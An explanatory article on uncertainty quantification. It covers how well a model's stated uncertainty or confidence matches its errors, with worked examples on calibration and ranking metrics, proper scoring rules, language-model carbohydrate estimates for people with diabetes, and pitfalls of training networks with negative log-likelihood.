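# Training a model's uncertainty to match its errors, and whether to trust a language model's stated confidence

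## Predictions, errors and stated uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far a prediction may be from the truth. An ordinary predictive model returns only a prediction, such as a price, a temperature or the label "cat". A model with uncertainty estimation also indicates how wrong that prediction may be, usually as a margin of error if the prediction is a number, or as a probability of being right if it can only be right or wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the aim as both making correct predictions and measuring their error.

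The subject is older than neural networks, and much of its mathematics comes from weather forecasting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it more urgent because they answer almost any question fluently, even when the answer is a guess. Valdenegro-Toro considers them the most socially relevant case and the hardest.

### Carbohydrates and insulin

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin. People with the condition dose insulin themselves, and the mealtime dose depends mainly on the carbohydrates in the food. Even most automated insulin pumps need someone to enter the amount of carbohydrate, according to *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*. People estimate this amount poorly, with errors ranging from 20.9% to 71.0% in the studies that paper cites.

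A language model can estimate a meal's carbohydrate content in seconds, but its accuracy depends heavily on the input. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, ChatGPT came close to clinicians' counts when given precise written descriptions of meals. Photos are harder. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a study on a diabetes-technology blog, tested four models on 13 meal photos, sending each photo to each model more than 500 times. One photo showed a cheese sandwich with 40 g of carbohydrate, according to the bread packet. Three of the models kept answering about 28 g, and the fourth averaged 74 g. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g, these errors would mean a dose 1.2 units too small or 3.4 units too large, and too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

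Newer models still have this problem. Li (2026), in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, tested eight of them in October 2026 on 802 photographed meals from a trial in which staff weighed all the food before and after each meal. The main measure was energy, not carbohydrate. With photos from before and after the meal, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, underestimated total energy by only 2.2%. But its average absolute error per meal was 16.7% of the average meal's energy, and over a full day of eating, about 95% of its errors would fall between 28% too low and 27% too high. For each of the other seven models, this daily range extended beyond 30% in at least one direction.

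A total that is 2.2% off is little help to a person with one plate in front of them. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that uncertainty about a concrete case is arguably more relevant in practice than the average accuracy that researchers often report. In *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, January 2026 advice for people with diabetes and their clinicians, Street recommends carefully reviewing every change in insulin dose that an AI suggests. That is sound, but checking an estimate by weighing the food takes about as much effort as the estimate was meant to save, so it would help to know which estimates are worth checking.

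In the photo study, Street, who also runs Diabettech, asked the models to rate their confidence in each food item from 0 to 1. The ratings had almost no relation to accuracy. The study used only 13 photos and models that have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about language models in general, but it does show that a number labelled "confidence" need not carry any information about error.

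### Error, spread and confidence

The absolute error, |e|, is the distance between a predicted number and the true one. If a model predicts 52 g and the meal contains 40 g, |e| is 12 g. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) measured the average absolute error on 4,826 written meal descriptions. Before any training on the task, two small open models, Qwen-3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, had average errors of about 18 g and 15 g, respectively.

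The predicted spread, σ, is the standard deviation that a model gives for its own numerical prediction. It is available before the true value is known, whereas the error is not. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a prediction of 50 g with σ = 10 g means that the true value should lie within 10 g of the prediction about two times in three and within 20 g about 95% of the time.

σ is different from the scatter among a model's answers to a repeated question, though the two are easily confused. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, 2026) measured that scatter for 20 meals, with two photos of each meal and 60 requests per photo. It drew conclusions only about precision because it did not compare the answers with what the meals contained. Precise answers can still be far from the true value. In the Diabettech study,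 Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the cheese-sandwich question 510 times with almost no variation, and every answer was 12 g too low.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100%, meant as the probability that an answer is correct. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, also use the word for scores on other scales. Confidence in a numerical answer needs a tolerance, because estimates are almost never exactly right. For example, one of the training schemes that Dhaliwal and colleagues tested counts a carbohydrate estimate as correct if it is within 7.5 g. Verbalised confidence is confidence that a language model states in its answer, as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". The model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not reflect any internal measurement.

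### Calibration and ranking

Margins around numbers and probabilities of being right look like different things, but one requirement covers both. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *CLUE*, write it as

E[error | uncertainty = u] = u

where E stands for the expected value, or long-run average, and the bar reads "given". Collect all the outputs to which a model attached uncertainty u, average their errors, and the result should be u.

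When an answer is either right or wrong, the error is 0 or 1 and the uncertainty is one minus the confidence. The average error is the share of wrong answers, so answers with 70% confidence should be wrong 30% of the time. For numerical predictions, the error in the equation is the squared error e², and the uncertainty is σ². Predictions with σ = 10 g should have an average squared error of 100 g².

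A model's σ should match the root mean square of its errors, not their average size. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a study of chemical data, that for normally distributed errors the average of |e| is √(2/π) times σ, or about 0.8σ. With σ = 10 g, the average miss should therefore be about 8 g. A model whose σ equalled its average miss would understate the spread of its errors by about a fifth.

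Calibration means that a model's stated uncertainty matches its errors in size, while ranking means that outputs with higher uncertainty tend to have larger or more frequent errors. A model can have either property without the other. Suppose it answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each and gets seven right. Its confidence is calibrated, but it doesn't help to find the three wrong answers, because it is the same for all ten. Now suppose the model had given 95% confidence to the seven right answers and 90% to the three wrong ones. Checking the least confident answers first would then find all three errors, but the confidence would be badly calibrated, since none of the answers at 90% is right.

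Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the use. Someone deciding whether a figure is safe enough to act on needs a calibrated probability, while someone choosing which of a hundred figures to check only needs them ranked well by uncertainty. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* makes a similar point about choosing molecules to add to a training set, where the relative level of uncertainty may matter more than its calibrated value. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, for example with expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration and AUROC or AUSE for ranking.

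### Noise, ignorance and the single observed error

Errors have two sources. One is noise in the data or the outcome, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading differs slightly and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. The noise may be the same for every input or vary between inputs, as it presumably does between a packaged sandwich and a pan of paella.

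Other errors come from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to gaps in what the model has learned. A classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will do badly on cats, and more cat pictures will help.

The usual test for dividing uncertainty into two parts is whether more information would reduce it, but this test is less clear-cut than it looks. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that the division depends on the definitions and on the class of models under consideration. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites earlier work by Baan and colleagues that treats the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility as separate questions. For example, no number of photos of a meal will show how much sugar went into the sauce, but the recipe would. The division does not matter for the equation above, because the observed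 error contains both parts and u has to cover their sum.

Nobody ever observes the true uncertainty of a single case, and this matters for training. A meal has one carbohydrate content, and the model's estimate of it has one error. If σ = 10 g is exactly right and errors are normally distributed, the error will be under 5 g about 38% of the time and over 20 g about 5% of the time. A single error of 3 g or 22 g therefore does not show that σ was wrong. Rasmussen and colleagues demonstrated this by simulation. They drew one error from each of ten normal distributions with steadily increasing σ, and the order of the errors matched the order of the σ values only loosely, although every σ was correct by construction. When they averaged 100 draws at each σ, the two orders agreed perfectly. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the lack of ground-truth uncertainties, and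 the inability to evaluate the uncertainty of a single decision, among the field's problems.

Datasets therefore contain true answers, from which the model's errors can be calculated, but no correct σ values for it to learn from. Training has to use each actual error as a noisy substitute for the expected one. This can work because, if a model must choose one value of u for many similar cases, the value that minimises the total squared gap between u and e² is the average of e², as the equation requires. Chance variation in individual errors averages out only when there are enough similar cases. For a rare kind of meal, the model may learn too small a value of u from a run of lucky predictions.

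### Scores that reward honest confidence

Right-or-wrong answers raise the same problem, since the outcome is 0 or 1 even when the stated confidence is 0.7. Scoring the confidence against the outcome requires a rule, and some of the obvious rules do not work.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. Let p be the true probability that the answer is correct. With probability p the score is (1 − c)², and otherwise it is c², so the expected score is

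p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on c. The term (c − p)² is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence is the true probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, uses the Brier score because an agent cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence.

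Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example in which someone believes an event has probability 0.6. If the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and reporting 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty is the absolute difference, exaggerating lowers it, from 0.48 for reporting 0.6 to 0.47 for 0.65 and 0.40 for 100%. A model trained with the absolute difference would learn to report 100% for anything more likely than not.

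A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier's work in 1950 on a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. It penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, and its penalty has no upper limit. Both scores can be used to train a model as well as to evaluate it. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the average score drives the stated probabilities towards the true ones. With limited data, the choice of score matters because different proper scores lead to different imperfect models.

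A proper score combines calibration and ranking in one number. In the ten-question example, giving every answer 70% confidence produces an average Brier score of 0.21. Giving the right answers 95% and the wrong ones 90% produces a worse score, about 0.245, even though it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Anyone who needs to know how well the confidences rank the answers has to measure that separately.

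### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual loss is the logarithmic score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule, but here it scores predictions about which token comes next, not about whether an answer is true.

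Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a smaller set of prompts with example answers. For the carbohydrate task, Dhaliwal and colleagues wrote answers that break a meal into its items, estimate the carbohydrate in each and add up the estimates. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers. A program, a person or another model gives each answer a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that received higher rewards more likely. Dhaliwal and colleagues tried two kinds of reward. The first was 1 for a figure within 7.5 g of the true value and 0 otherwise, and the second shrank gradually as the error grew. Under the first, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded estimate, and any confidence the model states beside the figure has no effect on the reward. If the reward is to teach the model to state its confidence accurately, it has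 to depend on that confidence, through a rule that does not favor exaggeration.

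## How the match between uncertainty and error is measured

Most measures of uncertainty are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model estimates the carbohydrate in five meals and gives a predicted spread with each estimate:

| Meal | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread σ (g) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Absolute error (g) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

The larger errors mostly come with the larger σ, but B has a larger error than C despite having a smaller σ. The same is true of D compared with E.

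### Measuring the order

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its place in the list, from smallest to largest, and correlates the places. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of predictions and d is the difference between a prediction's two places. Meal A is in first place on both lists, and each of the other four is one place off, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

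Sparsification is closer to how someone might use the uncertainty estimates. An evaluator discards the prediction with the largest σ, recalculates the average error of the rest, and repeats. The evaluator then starts again with all the predictions, this time discarding the one with the largest actual error at each step. Researchers call this best possible order the oracle.

| Predictions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
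|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, largest σ removed first (g) | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average error, largest error removed first (g) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gap (g) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) summarises the gaps in one number. The formula in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the gaps by the average error of the whole set, which removes the units. Here the average gap is 0.3 g and the average error is 5 g, so the AUSE is 0.06. Removing meals in random order would keep the average error at about 5 g throughout and give an AUSE of 0.4.

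If we halve every σ, to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 g, the order of the meals stays the same, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.8 and every gap is the same as before. But the σ values now imply that the model is twice as precise, even though its errors haven't changed.

### Measuring the size

Coverage is the share of errors that fall within a stated margin. With the original σ values, the errors of A, C and E are within σ. That is three of the five, or 60%, close to the 68% expected for normally distributed errors. After the halving, only the errors of A and C are within σ. A margin of 1.96σ should contain 95% of errors, and it contained 95.9% for the model in *Solar-GECO* by Li, Puel and colleagues (2025), which predicts the efficiency of solar cells.

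Coverage can be good overall even when individual σ values are wrong, because values that are too small can offset values that are too large. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated this by taking normally distributed errors, then enlarging the errors with σ below 5 by 25% and shrinking those with σ above 5 by 20%. This made every σ wrong, yet the overall distribution of e/σ looked almost perfectly normal. They found the same pattern in seven of nine real models of a chemical property, which looked almost perfectly calibrated on average although their small σ values were too small and their large ones too large.

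The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), from *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), guards against this by checking predictions with similar σ together. Sort the predictions by σ and split them into B bins. In each bin b, calculate the root mean square of the σ values, RMV_b, and of the errors, RMSE_b. Then

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b

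Meals A and B go in the low-uncertainty bin and the other three go in the high-uncertainty bin. In the low bin, RMV is 3.16 g and RMSE is 3.61 g, a gap of 14% of RMV. In the high bin, they are 8.16 g and 6.81 g, a gap of 17%. The ENCE is the average of these two relative gaps, 0.15. It rises to 0.97 when the predicted standard deviations are halved.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the logarithmic score applied to the probability density that the model's normal distribution gives to the true value, averaged over the predictions:

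NLL = ½ × average of [ln(2π) + ln σ² + e²/σ²]

The last term penalises errors that are large relative to σ. Enormous σ values would make that term small, so the ln σ² term penalises large σ. For the five meals, the NLL is 2.95, and halving σ raises it to 3.40.

| Measure | Original σ | Every σ halved |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AUSE | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Errors within σ | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
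| ENCE, two bins | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| NLL | 2.95 | 3.40 |

Measures with the same name may also differ between papers. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), for example, uses squared quantities in its ENCE formula. On the five meals with the original σ values, that version gives 0.30 instead of 0.15.

### Why likelihood mixes accuracy with calibration

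Suppose a second model's errors on the five meals are half as large as the first's, but its σ values are a quarter as large. The second model is clearly overconfident, since only two of its five errors are within σ. But its NLL is 2.71, better than the first model's 2.95, because its estimates are more accurate. Someone choosing by NLL would therefore pick the model whose σ values match its errors less well.

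Kelen, Jung and Benczúr, in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, object to NLL because the theory of proper scoring rules assumes a fixed distribution that the forecaster tries to match. If the outcome contains no noise, the only uncertainty is the model's own error, so models with different errors have different distributions to match. The model with the lower NLL may then not be the one that describes its own errors better. Rasmussen and colleagues add that a more accurate model can have the lower NLL even when its uncertainties are completely random.

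*Approaching Neural Network Uncertainty Realism* (2021) instead uses only the ratio e²/σ². This ratio should average 1 whether the predictions are good or bad. For the five meals it averages 0.76, or 3.05 after the σ values are halved. The average has the same weakness as overall coverage, because σ values that are too small can cancel others that are too large.

NLL is still a reasonable training loss, because users normally want small errors as well as accurate uncertainty estimates, and proper scores generally reward both. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) builds on a way of splitting such scores into a calibration part and a sharpness part, where sharpness is roughly how specific the forecasts are. A lower total doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates are better, since it can also come from smaller errors. The comparison is fair when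 two sets of σ values belong to the same predictions, because the errors are then identical.

### The ceiling on correlation

The correlation between σ and |e| is easy to report but harder to interpret than it seems, because even a model whose σ values are all exactly right will not reach 1, and usually will not come close.

To see why, write each error as e = σz, where z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every σ is right, z is pure luck and has nothing to do with σ. The average of |z| is √(2/π), about 0.798, and its variance is 1 − 2/π, about 0.363. Let m be the average of σ over the test set, s its standard deviation, and v = s/m, which measures how much σ varies relative to its average. Then

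covariance of σ and |e| = 0.798 s²

variance of |e| = s² + 0.363 m²

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

correlation = 0.798 s² / (s √(s² + 0.363 m²)) = 0.798 v / √(v² + 0.363)

If the standard deviation of σ is a fifth of its average (v = 0.2), the correlation is about 0.25. It rises to 0.51 at v = 0.5 and 0.68 at v = 1, but stays below 0.80 however much σ varies. No other signal calculated from the same inputs can achieve a higher correlation, because the rest of the error is random once σ is known.

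For the five meals, v is 0.47, so correct σ values of these sizes would give a correlation of about 0.49 over many meals. The actual Pearson correlation is 0.8, which is higher by chance, as is common with only five predictions.

The simulations by Rasmussen and colleagues agree with the formula. With correct σ values spread over a wide range, the Spearman correlation was 0.55. When the largest σ was only three times the smallest, which they consider more realistic for chemical data, it was 0.31. They therefore suggest a reference value for each test set, calculated by drawing an artificial error from each of the model's σ values, computing the correlation, and averaging over about 1,000 repetitions. This average is the correlation the model would have if its σ values were right.

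Their nine random forest models of the chemical property had correlations between 0.10 and 0.14, against reference values of 0.18 to 0.21. The shortfall is real, but much smaller than the distance to 1 suggests. In the forest with the most training data, the typical error was still almost twice as large in the most uncertain group of molecules as in the least uncertain group. A neural network for another property had a much higher correlation of 0.41, but its reference value was also higher, at 0.56, and its larger σ values were much too large. Much of its apparent advantage came from σ varying more on that dataset.

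A low correlation can therefore come from a perfect predictor, and correlations from different test sets are not comparable. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, reaches the same conclusion from nine chemical and materials datasets and advises checking only that the correlation is positive.

Pernot also found that the reference values depend on the assumed shape of the errors. In seven or eight of the nine datasets, the errors were clearly not normal, usually because extreme errors were too common. Under Student's t with six degrees of freedom, an alternative Pernot uses in which extreme errors are more common, the maximum correlation at v = 0.5 falls from 0.51 to 0.45. Pernot prefers a sparsification curve that tracks the root mean square error, and compares it with a simulated curve that hardly depends on the assumed shape, instead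 of with the oracle.

### A weather model with informative but tiny margins

A student project at ETH Zürich also produced σ values that were too small, like the halved ones. Passos (2026), in *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling*, trained a neural network to turn coarse temperature data, with points about 11 km apart, into daily maximum temperatures over Switzerland on a 1 km grid. The main version, trained on ten years of data, had an average absolute error of 1.31 °C, and its σ had a correlation of 0.74 with the absolute error. But the standard deviation of e/σ was about 8.7 when it should have been 1, and across four versions of the model the 90% intervals contained only 16.5% to 20% of the true temperatures.

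A correlation of 0.74 is suspiciously close to the ceiling. For single predictions with normal errors, σ would need a standard deviation about 1.5 times its average to reach it. Passos presents the figure alongside maps of uncertainty and error, so it may compare averages for each location, where most of the random variation in daily errors has cancelled out. If so, it is good evidence that the model identifies difficult places, such as high mountains, but weaker evidence that it identifies difficult days.

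The project's main score for the whole forecast was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast with cumulative distribution F and a true value y, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 for values of x at or above y and 0 below. Lower is better, the units are those of the prediction, and for a forecast that is just one number the CRPS equals the absolute error. It is a proper score, and like NLL it mixes accuracy with calibration. The weather model's CRPS was 1.21 °C, less than half that of simple interpolation, despite the very poor margins. If its errors were normal and its σ values right, the CRPS would be the average absolute error divided by √2, or about 0.93 °C. The good result was due to accurate temperatures, and the margins added little.

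Passos also tested the model with parts of the coarse input missing. With only a quarter of the input points, the average error rose from 1.31 to 1.51 °C, but the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.27. With a tenth of the points, the correlation was zero. The uncertainty estimates lost most of their value while the predictions were still fairly good, so a ranking measured under good conditions may not hold when the input changes.

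### Which measure to trust

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared AUSE, Spearman correlation, NLL and a calibration error. The calibration error checks what share of true values falls below the model's predicted point for each of a series of probability levels, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. They created four artificial datasets with known true distributions: one with constant noise, one with varying noise, one with two likely outcomes for each input, and one with a gap in the training data. They trained an ensemble of five networks on each dataset, along with an energy-based model, which can represent distributions of any shape.

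They judged the calibration error the most stable and the easiest to interpret, and found that all four measures stabilized with test sets of about 1,000 predictions. AUSE does not fall to zero even for a perfect forecaster. The true distribution scored 0.23 with varying noise and 0.59 with constant noise, where σ is the same everywhere and so cannot be used to rank the predictions.

The dataset with two outcomes shows that a model can rank its errors almost perfectly by uncertainty and still predict the wrong distribution. The true values lie near one of two curves, equally far above and below a midpoint. The ensemble predicted the midpoint with a wide margin of uncertainty, so it was nearly always wrong, but the size of its error depended almost entirely on the input. Its AUSE was nearly perfect at 0.007, while its NLL was far worse than that of the energy-based model, which had learned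 both curves. The ceiling of 0.80 does not apply here, because chance had little effect on the size of the error.

The study also advises against Spearman correlation, but its evidence is doubtful. It reports a correlation of 0.03 for the true distribution with varying noise, where the ceiling formula gives about 0.5. For the ensemble with the nearly perfect AUSE, it reports −0.04, although an almost perfect order should give a correlation near 1. The calculation probably contains a mistake. The chemistry studies make a better case against comparing correlations between test sets.

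Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, tested 13 calibration measures on 26 datasets, some of them deliberately miscalibrated. The measures often disagreed about whether the same adjustment had made a model better or worse, so a researcher could pick whichever one gave a favourable result. The most dependable were ENCE and a criterion that combines the width of the intervals with a penalty when they contain too few of the true values.

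Pernot, by contrast, considers ENCE unsuitable for deciding whether a model is calibrated. Even perfect σ values give an ENCE above zero, because the errors in each bin vary by chance. With normally distributed errors, it would be about 0.18 for bins of 10 predictions and 0.06 for bins of 100. ENCE also depends heavily on the number of bins. For the five meals, it is 0.13 with one bin, 0.15 with two and 0.34 with five. These positions are compatible if ENCE is used only to compare methods on the same test set with the same bins, which Pernot accepts. An ENCE of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another is little evidence of which model is better calibrated.

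All these measures group predictions by σ or pool them all, so they do not test whether σ is right for each kind of input. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, calls this property adaptivity. For example, a carbohydrate model could have the right average error among all estimates with σ = 10 g, even though its margins were too narrow for soups and too wide for sandwiches. Detecting this requires separate results for soups and sandwiches.

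### Measures for right-or-wrong answers

When an answer is simply right or wrong, the usual measure of size is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

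Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

AUROC measures how well confidence orders the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers here make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and the same confidence in 850, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. As with correlation, honest probabilities do not guarantee a perfect score. Here, half of the less confident answers are wrong, and the model has no information about which ones.

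Two changes to the stated confidence separate the measures completely:

- **Give every answer 70% confidence.** This equals the overall accuracy, so the ECE is still 0. But every pair is now tied, and the AUROC drops to 0.5, which is chance.
- **Squeeze all confidences into the range from 90% to 99%.** If a confidence c becomes 0.90 + 0.09c, the two groups move to 98.1% and 94.5%. Their order is the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.74. The average confidence is now 96.3% for answers that are right 70% of the time, and the ECE jumps to 0.26.

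A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers (risk) against the share of answers accepted (coverage), with the most confident answers accepted first. In the example, accepting every answer gives a risk of 30%, while accepting only the more confident half gives 10%. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.161 here, compared with 0.300 for a random order and 0.050 for a perfect one.

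The prediction rejection ratio puts the result on a scale where a random order scores about 0 and a perfect order scores 1. It is the improvement over a random order divided by the largest possible improvement, here (0.300 − 0.161) / (0.300 − 0.050), or about 0.56.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, prefer the rejection ratio because it depends much less on the model's accuracy. They tested models that answer questions about images, with and without step-by-step reasoning. On two difficult benchmarks, reasoning improved a variant of the area under the risk–coverage curve but worsened the rejection ratio. The models made fewer mistakes overall, but their confidence, based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, was less useful for identifying the mistakes that remained. The improvement in area alone could have wrongly suggested that this confidence had become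 more useful.

### Bins, small samples, ties and accuracy

ECE depends on how answers are binned, because underconfidence and overconfidence within a bin cancel. The earlier example of seven right answers at 95% confidence and three wrong ones at 90% has an ECE of 0.235 if both confidence values share a bin and 0.305 if they fall in separate bins.

Small samples inflate ECE. If a model's answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, a bin with ten of them will still show an average gap of about 0.11 by chance. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the gap shrinks to about 0.01. A small test set can make a calibrated model appear miscalibrated, and using more bins makes this worse.

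Ties affect the risk–coverage curve, and they are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers. Suppose someone rejects the 20 least confident answers in the 100-question example. The 50 answers at 50% confidence are tied for least confident, so any 20 of them could be rejected. The error rate among the remaining 80 answers could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%, depending on which 20 are rejected, and would average 25% if they were chosen at random. A program that breaks ties by file order can produce a misleadingly good or bad curve if right and wrong answers are not evenly mixed in the file.

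These scores also depend on how hard the test is. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right and 0.45 on a test where it gets half right. The AURC also rises on harder questions, even when the model's confidence ranks its answers equally well. AUROC does not depend directly on the share of right answers, but it does depend on the mix of questions. Adding very easy questions that the model answers correctly and confidently will raise it, even though the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on the difficult questions.

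### When the measurement decides the winner

These details can change which kind of confidence looks better. Researchers can ask a language model to state its confidence, or they can calculate a score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Earlier comparisons of the two methods reached different conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that how researchers took the measurements may partly explain why.

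They tested each of five open models on four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict of right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they calculated its token probability. That text was either the bare question or the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

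The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, well below the stated confidence's 0.702. After the original prompt, its average rose to 0.757, above that of the stated confidence, and its AUROC improved in all 20 combinations. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the change of text must have reordered the answers, not just shifted all their scores.

The token score's average ECE was almost the same in both versions, 0.309 and 0.308, even though the average score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The score was usually far too low in the first case and always too high in the second, and the two errors happened to be about equally large. Which version was better calibrated depended on how accurate the model was. By either ECE or AUROC, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases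 where the statistical evidence was clear in both versions.

Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, even when the instruction didn't ask for confidence. Requiring answers to match the reference exactly also changed the ECE difference between the two methods, by 0.181 with the bare question and 0.005 with the original prompt. Using another formula to estimate ECE changed this difference by at most 0.027.

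The main experiments used short factual questions and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or long answers. They recommend publishing the full prompt and the marking rule, and reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. When a model scores its own answers to decide whether to give them, they advise calculating the token score after the prompt that produced the answer, because that matches actual use.

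## Training a predicted spread to follow the size of the error

Most neural networks that give a σ learn it from their own errors. The network has two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ², with a final function that keeps the variance positive. Nix and Weigend described this design in 1994, and it is still the standard one. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from the previous section. For one example with true value y and error e = y − μ, leaving out a constant, the loss is

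½ ln σ² + e² / (2σ²)

Suppose many meals have exactly the same description, so the network has to give them all the same variance, v. Their average loss is

L(v) = ½ ln v + E[e²] / (2v)

and its derivative is

dL/dv = (v − E[e²]) / (2v²)

The derivative is negative while v is below the expected squared error and positive once v is above it, so the loss is lowest at v = E[e²]. If the expected squared error is 100 g², the average loss is 2.80 at σ = 10 g, 3.12 at 20 g and 3.61 at 5 g. Halving the correct σ therefore raises the loss more than doubling it does. Valdenegro-Toro gives variance attenuation as another name for this loss, because the network can only offset a large error by raising the variance.

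The expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the squared distance between μ and the true average for that input. A large σ can therefore mean that a meal is hard to predict, or that the network hasn't learned to predict it yet. The loss does not separate the two cases, which can cause trouble during training.

### When a large variance stops the prediction from improving

The gradient determines the direction and size of each training step. For the prediction μ, the gradient of the NLL is

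dL/dμ = (μ − y) / σ²

Under ordinary squared-error training, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is proportional to μ − y, where y is the true value, so the largest errors get the largest corrections. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) divides this gradient by the predicted variance σ², so the network barely adjusts its predicted mean where σ is large.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* ("heteroscedastic" means that the spread varies between inputs). They trained a network on a simple sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. Squared-error training fitted the wave in 100,000 updates, but training with the NLL still fitted part of it badly after 10 million.

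The network first fitted roughly a straight line and raised σ to match the large errors. It then began to follow the curve at one end, where σ shrank. Suppose σ is 0.01 in the well-fitted part and 0.3 elsewhere. The factor 1/σ² is 10,000 for a well-fitted point and about 11 for a badly fitted one, a ratio of 900. The badly fitted point has an error about 30 times larger, but its correction is still about 30 times smaller. As the well-fitted part keeps improving, its σ shrinks further and the imbalance grows.

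Giving less weight to uncertain points makes sense if they are noisy, because a model can learn little from them, but it does harm if they are merely difficult. In a simulated task about how an object slides when a robot acts on it, the NLL-trained network assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and largely stopped learning from it. That fraction contained the most important examples, those with non-trivial physical interactions.

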